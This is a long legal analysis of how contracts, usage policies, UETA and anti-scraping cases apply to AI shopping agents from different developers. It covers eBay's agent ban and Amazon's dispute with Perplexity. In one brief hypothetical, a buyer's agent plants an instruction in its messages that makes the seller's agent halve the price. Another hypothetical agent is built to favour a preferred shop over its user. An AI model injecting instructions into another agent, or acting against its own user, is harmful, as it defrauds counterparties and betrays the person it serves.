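# Can contracts and usage policies govern interactions between AI agents from different developers?

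## Who is bound when one company's agent deals with another's

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or messaging, towards a goal set by a person or firm, called its user. The company that builds and offers the agent is its developer, and many developers rent the underlying model from another company, the model provider. Agents do much of their work on systems that neither the user nor the developer owns. The owners of those systems try to control agents with the agreements they already use for people and ordinary software: terms of service, which are the contract a service offers to everyone who uses it; usage policies, which list permitted and forbidden uses and bind through the terms of service; and licences for an API, the interface through which one company's software uses another's service. The power of these agreements over agents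 depends first on who has agreed to them.

An agent's dealings with outside parties take three forms. It may act on another company's platform (a website, marketplace, messaging service or exchange). *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user who had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay for several weeks, until Muse lost access to the site. An agent may also call another company's API, for example to analyze a dataset, using a key that belongs to a particular account. Or it may deal directly with the agent on the other side of a bargain (the counterparty agent), which usually comes from a different developer.

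### The contracts behind one sale

In the sale of a used camera, for example, the buyer might use an agent from developer A and the seller one from developer B. Both people have accounts on a marketplace, platform C. A's agent runs on a model from provider P, and B's runs on a model from provider Q. The two agents exchange messages and agree on a price, and once the buyer's agent places the order, seven contracts exist.

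| Contract | Parties | What it usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| A's terms of service | Buyer and A | What the buyer may have the agent do, and who answers for its mistakes |
| B's terms of service | Seller and B | The same, for the seller's agent |
| C's terms of service | Buyer and C | Conduct on the marketplace, including automated buying |
| C's terms of service | Seller and C | Listings, fees, automated selling |
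| P's API terms and usage policy | A and P | What A may build on the model and let its users do |
| Q's API terms and usage policy | B and Q | The same, for B |
| The sale | Buyer and seller | The camera, the price, delivery |

The table has no row for A and B, the two companies whose software did the negotiating, because they have normally signed nothing with each other. They may not even know about each other. A usually has no contract with C unless it has opened a developer account there or formed a partnership with it. If A and B rent the same model, both have duties under the same usage policy, but each owes them to the provider, and neither can enforce the other's duties.

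These gaps matter because of privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties and, with some exceptions, can be enforced only by them. Suppose that A's agent includes a line in its messages that works as an instruction to the seller's agent, which B developed, and B's agent halves the price. The seller may have a complaint against the buyer over the sale. C can act against the buyer, whose account sent the messages. P can act against A if P's usage policy forbids the trick. But B, whose product failed its customer, has no contract to invoke against A. Using contracts alone, the seller would have to complain to C, C to the buyer, and the buyer to A, and the buyer has little reason to pass the complaint on after getting the camera at half price.

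As an exception to privity, two parties can write into their contract a right for an outsider to enforce it, although A has no obvious motive to give B such a right in its terms with the buyer. A more practical option is for a platform to require an agent's developer to sign an agreement before it admits the agent. The developer is then a party to that agreement.

### How an agent comes to accept terms

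A contract also needs assent. The stronger form of online assent is clickwrap, where a site shows its terms and requires each visitor to click a button marked "I agree". The weaker form is browsewrap, where a site only posts a notice, often behind a link at the foot of the page, that anyone who uses the site accepts its terms.

The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, distinguish using a website from clicking to accept its terms. If a visitor enters a site without identifying herself or indicating agreement to anything, the drafters see no legal relationship. If she has to click "agree" to conditions on using the information before she can reach it, and then breaks those conditions, they think the click should bind her. The click also helps with proof, because the owner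 can establish that she clicked by showing that nobody reaches the information without doing so. Mere use leaves much less evidence of agreement, and the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* gives browsewrap (terms meant to be accepted by use alone) that is too well hidden as one of the ordinary reasons online terms are unenforceable.

There is also a policy reason for caution about binding people through mere use of a site. In comments appended to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, argues that if websites could freely raise contractual barriers, people would risk serious liability unless they checked that they had permission to visit each one. But he grants that server operators need some right to refuse hostile visitors. He also asks why the law should not back a site that has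 made its wishes plain, and sees no easy answer.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building a system for a consumer company that logged every user's acceptance of every new version of its terms; the median user spent under four seconds on the screen. The law has long tolerated people accepting terms they haven't read. An AI agent raises a different problem, because it is not a person and cannot itself be party to a contract. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another with that other's authority, and Proskauer's attorneys warn that the AI industry's use of the word does not imply this. Whether anyone is bound depends on whether the law treats the software's act as the act of somebody who can make a contract.

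UETA treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The statute defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms that resulted. The drafters had in mind a carmaker's computer that orders parts within programmed limits and a supplier's computer that confirms the order and processes the shipment. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. According to Proskauer's attorneys, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted UETA, with minor variations. The Massachusetts text,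 on the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* page, follows the model's wording. New York has its own statute, which does not mention electronic agents, so a court there might turn to the federal E-SIGN Act. That Act protects contracts that electronic agents make if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

In the camera sale, the buyer and the seller very probably have a contract, even if neither was aware of the deal when their agents settled the price. If the buyer's agent clicked through C's terms, the click probably also binds the buyer to those terms. It does not obviously bind A, because the drafters' prefatory note attributes the machine's actions to "the user of the machine".

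This may not fit present-day agents well. The drafters wrote that the intention needed for a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine". That causes no trouble in the carmaker's case, because one firm sets the limits and uses the machine, but a shopper who rents an agent has programmed nothing. Proskauer's attorneys imagine a developer that builds its agent to favour a preferred shop over the user's interest. They doubt that this alone would shift liability from the user, but think a larger divergence from the user's interest might raise harder questions. The drafters foresaw part of the problem. They allowed that artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

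The statute's treatment of error is more clearly dated. Section 10 lets individuals avoid the effect of an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it and they act promptly and have taken no benefit. Proskauer's attorneys give the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and whose agent orders 101 two-packs. Section 10's protection does not apply there because the agent, not an individual, made the error. Unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the user must rely on the general law of mistake and the terms of the contracts. When both sides use agents, no individual is present to make the kind of error that Section 10 covers.

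Section 14 also leaves the content of the contract to ordinary law, which matters most when agents call each other directly, with no web page and possibly nothing to click. Kadaboina examines two widely used protocols. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents advertise their abilities and call one another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Both can establish who may call which function, but neither carries a versioned usage policy or a record that the caller accepted one. An agent might hold valid credentials for a data-analysis service and have no way to learn whether it may keep the results or pass them to a third agent. Kadaboina concludes that section 14 leaves the user bound by terms that the agent never evaluated.

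That conclusion goes further than the statute. Section 14 removes the objection that no human was aware of the deal, but it does not mean that anyone accepted terms that were never presented. If a person clicked through the service's terms when opening the account behind the API key, those terms bind the account holder, who may be the user or the developer. If nobody did, the calling agent looks rather like the drafters' anonymous visitor.

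### eBay's clause

eBay's User Agreement is a good specimen because its ban on agents is explicit and short. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, printed the old and new wording side by side. eBay posted the new version on 20 January 2026, and it took effect on 20 February for people who had agreed to an earlier one. Under the old wording users already promised not to use any robot, scraper or "other automated means to access our Services for any purpose" without eBay's prior express permission. The new wording adds a parenthesis after "automated means". It opens with "including, without limitation" and names "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of model on which most AI agents run) and then "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

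The change did not widen the ban, because the parenthesis only gives examples of automated means. eBay's email to users also presented the change as a clarification. The general wording therefore still covers an agent that asks its user to approve every order, although a reader could easily take the mention of human review to mean that approval makes the agent permissible. In practice, eBay is less strict than its text. Apetrei reports that in November 2026 an eBay spokesperson described the restrictions as less than a blanket ban and said that eBay permits AI search, discovery and some agent-assisted navigation in line with its policies.

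eBay's buyers and sellers made the promise. A developer with no eBay account has promised nothing by clicking. The agreement's wording also covers "using or accessing our Services", but this again relies on mere use, which is an especially weak basis for a claim against a developer whose product runs in its customers' browsers. eBay emailed notice of the change to its own customers. Steiner (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*, observed that neither the email nor the new agreement named any specific agent.

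An order that a buyer's agent places without human supervision can form a valid contract with the seller under section 14 and also breach the buyer's contract with eBay.

The clause defines none of its new terms. "Human review" might mean a tap to confirm each order, a glance at the basket, or a spending limit that the user set last week. Shopify's earlier bot policy, which eBay's closely resembles, was a little more exact. It forbade agents that complete a payment without "a final human review step", which at least specifies when the review must happen. An "LLM-driven bot" could be a crawler that harvests listings to train a model, or an assistant that reads a single listing aloud to a blind shopper. Although the clause depends on eBay's permission, it gives developers no procedure for obtaining it and users no way to check whether an agent has it.

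Outsiders have had to infer which agents eBay permits from other evidence, much of it in eBay's robots.txt, a file of advisory instructions for automated visitors. According to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025), the version for eBay's shopping carts barred every automated agent except Google's shopping bot. eBay later added blocks on specific bots from Perplexity, Anthropic, Amazon and others. It had also announced in January 2025 that it would work with OpenAI to test Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* inferred from that partnership that the ban "presumably" exempts ChatGPT while covering Amazon's and Perplexity's tools.

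It is unclear whether a user could rely on a line in robots.txt that lets one bot reach the cart pages as permission under eBay's User Agreement, and eBay's test with OpenAI is not a standing licence for every ChatGPT customer. Muse, for example, read listings for the watch collector while the clause was in force, then lost access. eBay did not explain why, and access was still intermittent as of 12 November 2026. The collector could not have worked out from the wording of the clause whether Muse was allowed.

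Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that eBay was doing what every retailer would do by accepting the AI companies that agree to a partnership and refusing the rest. If he is right, the exception for agents with eBay's permission matters more than the ban. A developer that wants reliable access has to negotiate, and once it signs, eBay has a contract with the company that designed the agent's behaviour. eBay's spokesperson said in November that the company was in discussions with potential partners.

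The wording is spreading. Morton (2026), in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*, found almost the same parenthesis in the terms that Depop will apply to its US users from 1 January 2027. Depop is a resale marketplace that eBay bought from Etsy in 2026. It still expressly allows cross-listing tools, which sellers use to post one item on several marketplaces. Its terms for the rest of the world keep an older ban on bots and other third-party software but omit the new examples, so American and British users of the same shopping agent will be under differently worded rules.

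### What a platform can do about a breach

The remedies differ mainly in whom they affect. Blocking is the most direct, needs no contract, and works against any developer's agent that the platform can recognise. Closing an account needs no court either, but it affects the user, who is also a customer. The platform can sue the user for breach of contract and claim damages, but it then has to prove a loss, which may be tiny for one unauthorised order. eBay's own arbitration clause, as Morton quotes it, lets each side bring claims against the other "only on an individual basis", so pursuing thousands of users would be slow. An injunction, a court order to stop, is far more useful to a platform if it can get one against the developer, because one order then covers every copy of the agent.

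If a developer has no contract with the platform, the platform needs another basis for its claim. It can allege that the developer induced users to breach their contract with the platform, which broadly means that the developer knew of the contract and deliberately caused the breach. It can allege trespass to chattels, an old tort of interference with another's goods that US courts have extended to computers. It can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, which also carries criminal penalties.

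The CFAA has become harder to use for this purpose. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity that when a shopping agent works through the user's own browser, the user, not the developer, accesses the site. The court left that ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists breach of contract, trespass to chattels and unfair competition among the claims that a violation of a site's terms can still support. But in a footnote that Goldman quotes in his comments on McCarthy's post, the court reassured Amazon that it may still regulate access through terms of service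 "for its users". A platform's most straightforward contract claim is therefore against its own customers, the people it least wants to sue.

Lawyers who act for retailers have adjusted their advice accordingly. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers to prohibit automated agents explicitly, obtain conspicuous consent to their terms, and keep records of cease-and-desist letters, blocking measures and attempts to get round them. The first two steps strengthen the retailer's contract with the user. The records would be useful against a developer, because a letter that it received and ignored is good evidence that it knew what its customers had promised.

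### Four tests

Four tests determine whether a rule of this kind governs agents in practice. *Reach* is whether the rule binds the party whose decisions produce the conduct; eBay's clause is more certain to bind the collector who used Muse than to bind Meta. *Detection* is whether anyone can see a breach, which is doubtful when an agent's requests look like those of a person using a browser. *Enforcement* is whether a breach has consequences, in court or out of it, serious enough to change what developers and users do. *Effect* is whether the rule reduces harm or only shifts it to someone else. A term that makes the buyer pay for the agent's mistakes can easily pass the first three tests without preventing a mistake like the order of 101 two-packs of dog food.

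## What 25 years of rules against scrapers and ticket bots achieved

eBay banned robots long before anyone sold an AI shopping agent, and it brought one of the first lawsuits over them. The early targets were scrapers, programs that request web pages and copy data out of them, and ticket bots, which buy seats faster than a person can. Most of these programs followed fixed scripts. Their makers, however, stood roughly where the developers of AI agents stand now, running or selling software that did its work on someone else's website, often against that website's terms.

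### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Bidder's Edge ran a site where shoppers could compare listings from many auction houses. To keep it current, its robot sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay's user agreement forbade robots from monitoring or copying its pages without written permission, and talks about a licence had failed. eBay blocked the IP addresses that it could connect to Bidder's Edge, but Bidder's Edge continued through proxies, which relay requests so that they seem to come from other addresses.

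In May 2000 a federal judge in California, Ronald Whyte, granted eBay a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until trial, against the auction aggregator Bidder's Edge. He relied on trespass to chattels (interference with someone's personal property), so eBay did not have to prove that Bidder's Edge had accepted its user agreement. The aggregator's robot accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of eBay's traffic and had not caused any crashes. But Whyte reasoned that if he allowed it, other aggregators would follow, and together they could slow the site or bring it down. Bidder's Edge appealed, then settled in 2001 and dropped the appeal.

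Trespass soon became harder to prove. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a former employee's mass emails to Intel staff, the California Supreme Court required proof that the intruder had impaired the computer or deprived its owner of its use for a substantial time. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied that test and refused to assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person with a browser does. The scraper may need only one file from a page for which the browser fetches dozens. On that reasoning, a marketplace would struggle to show harm from an agent that opens a few pages to buy a camera.

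### Ticketmaster v. RMG

RMG Technologies made software that ticket brokers used to buy tickets. Eric Goldman, who still teaches the case, discusses it in his comments on McCarthy's post about Amazon and Perplexity. He calls the facts murky, but he thinks RMG gave brokers the program and then kept helping them, for instance by relaying their purchase requests through its many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests.

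Ticketmaster's terms prohibited automated devices and limited how often a visitor could request pages. In October 2007 a federal judge in Los Angeles granted a preliminary injunction against RMG. She thought Ticketmaster was likely to win its contract claim, because RMG had used the site and the home page gave notice of the terms. She also accepted two copyright theories. The first was that visitors were licensed to view Ticketmaster's pages only if they followed the terms, so a visitor who broke them was making unlicensed copies in a computer's memory. The second was that RMG's program defeated the site's CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit people and stop programs. The CFAA claim did not support the injunction, because Ticketmaster had not put a figure on its loss. RMG stopped defending itself, and in 2008 the court entered a default judgment of about $18.2 million and a permanent injunction.

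Goldman asks how the case fits with the 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. Ticketmaster might now be able to win only against the brokers, or RMG's defeat might mean that Amazon can still win on other legal theories. He suggests that courts could reconcile the rulings by looking at how much the software's seller helps its users, though he expects that approach to produce inconsistent results and high legal bills. The fact that RMG relayed requests would count heavily against it, whereas in Perplexity's case the requests went directly from the user's browser to Amazon.

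### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's accounts on several social networks in one place. Its users supplied their Facebook logins, and in December 2008 Power used their accounts to send their friends invitations to its site. Facebook, whose terms restricted automated data collection, sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the day it learned of the campaign. Facebook then tried to get Power to sign its developer agreement and use its official interface. Power resisted, so Facebook blocked its IP address, and Power switched to other addresses.

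In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, and that Power could reasonably have thought its users' permission was enough until it received the letter. The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to her safe deposit box, but who walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out even though he has the friend's permission. Someone acting for an account holder therefore needed permission from both the holder and the platform, and the platform could withdraw its permission with a letter.

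Facebook won little money from eight years of litigation against Power. The lower court first awarded it about $3 million. In 2017, after the appeal, the court cut the award to about $80,000 because it counted only losses that followed Facebook's cease-and-desist letter, but it kept a permanent injunction. Power had stopped operating years before. Ropes & Gray note that the Ninth Circuit had focused on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity won in 2026 by challenging that assumption.

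### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about, for example, which of their staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited scraping. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter much like Facebook's, demanding that it stop and invoking the CFAA. hiQ sued first. Judge Edward Chen, in San Francisco, ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ while the case went on, because he doubted that an owner can withhold "authorisation" to see a page that is open to everyone. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2019.

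In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people entitled to use a computer exceed their access under the CFAA when they enter areas that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) calls this a "gates-up-or-down" test of whether entry is restricted at all.

The Supreme Court sent hiQ's case back to be reconsidered in light of that ruling, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result, reasoning that a public profile has no access barrier to bypass. That decision remains binding in the western states the court covers, and for some years people who scraped public pages treated it as general permission to do so.

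LinkedIn could still rely on its user agreement, which bound hiQ because hiQ had held a company account. In November 2022 Judge Chen ruled that hiQ had breached the agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles that its contractors had set up to view pages while logged in. hiQ argued that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and had done nothing, and he left that defence for trial. By December hiQ had little business left, and the parties agreed to a judgment under which it owed $500,000 and accepted a permanent injunction, so there was no trial.

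The judgment sets no precedent because the parties agreed to it, and $500,000 was a small sum to LinkedIn, a Microsoft subsidiary. The judgment still matters because LinkedIn got an injunction for breach of contract against scraping that the CFAA did not forbid, although doing so took five and a half years.

### The two Bright Data cases

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells ready-made datasets, scraping tools and access to a proxy network. Meta and X both sued it in 2023. After hiQ's defeat, Bright Data looked like an ideal defendant for a contract claim because it was identifiable, had money and customers, and held accounts on the platforms.

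Meta's terms prohibited collecting data "using automated means" without permission, and Bright Data was selling a dataset of 615 million Instagram records for $860,000. But in January 2024, Judge Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who had also presided over hiQ's case, ruled for Bright Data in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd*. The terms governed "your use" of Facebook and Instagram, and he read them as covering only what account holders do while logged in. Bright Data had used its accounts for advertising and scraped while logged out, as anyone without an account could. Part of the evidence against Meta was that its 2009 terms had claimed to bind anyone who used the site, "whether or not you are a registered member", and Meta had since removed those words. The judge found Meta's reading of the current terms arguable too, but when a standard contract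 is unclear and users cannot negotiate it, courts rule against the company that wrote it.

Meta also couldn't prove its suspicion that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Its anti-scraping analysts spent hours on the question with full access to Meta's own systems, but produced no record that Bright Data could only have obtained by logging in. They did show that Bright Data's tools got past CAPTCHAs, but the judge said, as he had in hiQ's case, that getting past a CAPTCHA is different from getting past a password.

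McCarthy (2024) reported in *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data* that Meta dropped the rest of the case within weeks and waived its right to appeal. Instead, Meta rewrote its terms. Facebook's developer pages now quote a ban on automated collection that applies "regardless of whether" the collector is logged in, and Social Media Today reported that this wording was new. The change should cover an account holder who logs out before scraping. It does much less against someone with no account, because the judge also said that people who never see the terms cannot be bound by them. Bright Data had already closed its accounts and written to Meta that it rejected the terms "in any context for any reason".

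X at first lost its case against Bright Data on a different and potentially much broader ground, federal copyright law. X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent. X argued that Bright Data had accepted them twice, by using the site and by registering the account @bright_data, which dated from 2016 or earlier. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed the whole complaint. He held that federal copyright law overrode X's claims about copying and selling data, even if a contract existed.

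The judge reasoned that X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which doesn't include the right to stop others from copying them. In his view, X was using its terms to create that right for itself, on hundreds of millions of posts a day, while avoiding the legal burdens of owning content. This took from users the choice of who may copy their posts, blocked copying that the law permits as fair use, and restricted the copying of facts, which copyright leaves free to everyone. Lawyers call this conflict preemption, which means that state law, including contract law, gives way where it obstructs the purpose of a federal statute. The judge was also unimpressed by X's motives, since X sold the same data through its API.

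The law firm Skadden (2024) said the decision arguably departed significantly from many years of cases, in which courts asked only whether a contract claim contained some "extra element" beyond copying. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* is a favorable post on Goldman's blog that describes the decision as one of very few to apply conflict preemption to terms of service.

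X then filed a stronger complaint about the load on its servers. It alleged that scrapers made up only 3 to 5 per cent of its total traffic but as much as 99 per cent of requests to some parts of the site, and that they forced it to spend over $100 million a year on extra capacity. In November 2024 Judge Alsup let the claims about access go ahead, as a later order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024) records, and again refused those about copying and selling. The surviving claims included breach of contract, trespass and interference with contract. The interference claim matters most for agent developers, because X alleged that Bright Data sold tools that customers used to break their own contracts with X. X cited the API fees those customers would otherwise have paid as one measure of its loss. The judge found the theory plausible enough to proceed but did not find it proved.

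Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reported in April that X would have to answer most of Bright Data's counterclaims, which accused X of using its terms to monopolise public data. By June, the two companies had settled in principle, according to MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025). No appeals court has reviewed either Bright Data decision, and other trial judges are free to disagree with both.

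Judge Alsup's copyright reasoning is about copying. Even if other courts follow it, it would have little bearing on eBay's ban on agents that place orders without human review, because that ban restricts buying, which copyright law barely addresses.

### robots.txt

Most sites fall back on robots.txt for visitors who have not agreed to any terms. This file sits at a fixed address on the site and lists the pages that the owner asks particular bots, or all bots, to leave alone. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. The file cannot stop a bot that ignores it, and the 2022 standard states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

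US courts have mostly treated robots.txt as a notice. In eBay's case against Bidder's Edge, the file helped to show that eBay had not consented to the robot. Publishers have argued that a bot that ignores the file breaks US copyright law by circumventing a technical lock. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in December 2025, in the publisher Ziff Davis's claim against OpenAI, and compared robots.txt to a sign that asks people to keep off the grass. A 2007 decision from Pennsylvania did treat the file as an access control, but the setting was unusual because the Internet Archive had chosen to honour such files in its Wayback Machine, so they actually blocked access to pages there.

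A site's failure to give bots instructions can also have legal effects. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court in Nevada found that an author had given Google an implied licence to store copies of his pages because he knew how to opt out and did not. The ruling gives some support to a user who argues that an agent has permission wherever eBay's robots.txt file does not block it, although eBay's user agreement requires express permission. Several newer formats try to attach terms to the file.

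### The BOTS Act

By 2016 ticket sellers had contracts, CAPTCHAs and the RMG judgment, but brokers were still buying in bulk. Congress responded with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which makes it unlawful for "any person" to circumvent a technological measure that a ticket issuer uses to enforce posted purchase limits or the rules of its queue. The act also forbids selling tickets obtained that way if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can seek civil penalties.

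The statute leaves the content of the rules to the platforms, so Ticketmaster or an artist still decides that the limit is six tickets. Congress added a duty that binds people who never agreed to the contract and a public body able to sue them, both of which the contract lacked. The Act covers only events at venues with room for more than 200 people. It protects technological measures, so it doesn't cover a limit that appears only in the contract terms.

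For years the FTC hardly used the BOTS Act. Its first cases came in January 2021, when three brokers agreed to pay a total of $3.7 million over purchases of more than 150,000 tickets (Robertson, *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*). The next case, in August 2025, was against Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. By the National Consumers League's count, this was only the second time in nearly a decade that the agency had enforced the Act. In September 2025 the FTC also sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026) lists the BOTS Act among the priorities that the agency's consumer protection director announced in March.

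According to the FTC, Key Investment Group bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, it used 49 accounts to buy 273. That averages fewer than six per account, so most of the accounts could have appeared to comply with the limit. The company's chief strategic officer, Taylor Kurth, had signed a settlement with Washington State in 2018 over software for getting around Ticketmaster's controls.

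The defendants replied that they used no bots and that Ticketmaster encouraged what they did. In April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case (*Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC*, 2026). The Act's operative text does not contain the word "bot," and the judge observed that people working together can do the same harm as a program. He added that the Act applies even if an issuer enforces its own policies laxly. Whether Ticketmaster condoned the purchases is a question of fact still to be decided, and The Daily Record (2026) noted that the FTC could lose on it. The judge also let the broker's separate suit against the FTC continue, and in May the FTC asked him to reconsider that decision (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*).

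On this reading, the Act would apply when an AI agent opens a second account to get round a ticket limit, just as it would if an ordinary script did so. It is less clear whether the user or the developer would be the person circumventing the limit. The Act's phrase "any person" does not settle that question, which RMG's case also raised.

The third round came in July 2026, against a Georgia broker that also traded as Smart Scalpers. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Elite Events and Tickets, LLC* (2026) alleges that the firm exceeded ticket limits at 2,431 events, bought 86,869 tickets to them, and made over $3.5 million in profit. Much of the buying was done by hand. The firm recruited people it called pullers, and one of its owners told more than fifty of them by email to "buy all we can" for a Tate McRae concert, using a new account, card number and email address if they had bought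 before. The settlement the FTC announced carries a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the defendants cannot pay it, and the agency will suspend the balance once it receives $300,000, less than a tenth of the alleged profit.

The 2021 and 2026 settlements total about $4 million, a weak deterrent when a single broker allegedly spent $57 million on tickets in a year. The orders do more than the fines, for example by barring Elite's owners from buying tickets with cards in anyone else's name. The FTC's complaints give figures for tickets and mark-ups but don't show whether fans found more seats at face value after a broker stopped.

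### Which defendants the rules stopped

Platforms did best against companies that they could identify and that had an account to lose, such as hiQ and BrandTotal. BrandTotal collected Facebook data through browser extensions. It and an affiliated company accepted a permanent ban on scraping Meta's platforms and paid what IAPP's *Meta settles data scraping lawsuit* reports as a "significant financial sum".

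A defendant's finances mattered less than one might expect. RMG defaulted, Power was defunct and hiQ nearly so, yet each ended up under an injunction. A solvent defendant may be able to pay damages, but it also has the money to fight back, as Bright Data did with its counterclaims against X. The difference between hiQ's defeat and Bright Data's win over Meta had more to do with the contract's wording and whether the platform could tie the scraping to a login.

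These cases probably overstate how well contracts work, because a platform can only sue a scraper it has identified. Scrapers that work anonymously from rented addresses rarely appear in the law reports. Even when X sued Bright Data, it could not say how much of the load on its servers came from the company. X alleged that Bright Data rotated through millions of IP addresses and came back after every block, and argued that only Bright Data now knew its share of the load.

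An AI shopping agent can fall on both sides of this line during a single purchase. While it compares prices on public pages, it may be an anonymous visitor whom the terms of service barely bind. Once it logs in to pay, it is using an account whose owner has clicked "I agree".

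## Amazon's attempt to keep out Perplexity's and Meta's shopping agents

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about what an agent does once a shopper has logged in. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy products. Amazon wants outside agents to identify themselves in its store and to leave when asked. It first made requests and tried a technical block, then turned to anti-hacking law. In September 2026 it began using contract against both Perplexity and Meta's new agent, Muse.

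### How Comet's assistant shops

Comet runs on the customer's laptop. When a customer asks its assistant for a kettle under $40, the assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. Software there works out the next step, perhaps typing "kettle" into the search box, and sends an instruction back to the laptop. The browser carries out the step and sends Amazon the kind of request it would send if the customer had typed the word. Amazon returns a page of kettles, and the cycle repeats until checkout. The fact that mattered most to the appeal judges, as the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes, was that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers."

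Perplexity still has a great deal of control over the assistant. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the judges accepted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. But every request reaches Amazon from the customer's machine.

An earlier Perplexity feature, Buy with Pro, instead placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter Kaba (2025) wrote to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf. Some of the accounts were Prime accounts, and customers risked trouble returning goods they had not bought in their own names. A court would have had little difficulty treating Perplexity as the visitor in those purchases.

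### From a request to an injunction

According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop those orders and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies settled on terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant operating in the store. It contacted Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, and asked Perplexity to follow the Agent Terms, which are part of Amazon's Conditions of Use.

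ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, has a copy of the wording. An agent must identify itself in every request by putting "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser or bot making the request, though the sender can falsify it. The agent must not conceal that it is an agent, and it must stay out of any Amazon service if Amazon has asked it to. Complying with the identification rule therefore makes it easy for Amazon to keep an agent out. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity could therefore expect Amazon to block an assistant that gave its name.

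The Agent Terms do poorly on the test of reach. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), people who use the service accept the conditions for themselves and for "others who use any Amazon Service under your account". But Perplexity, not the ordinary Comet user, controls what Comet puts in the user-agent string, and a customer's acceptance of the conditions does not normally bind Perplexity.

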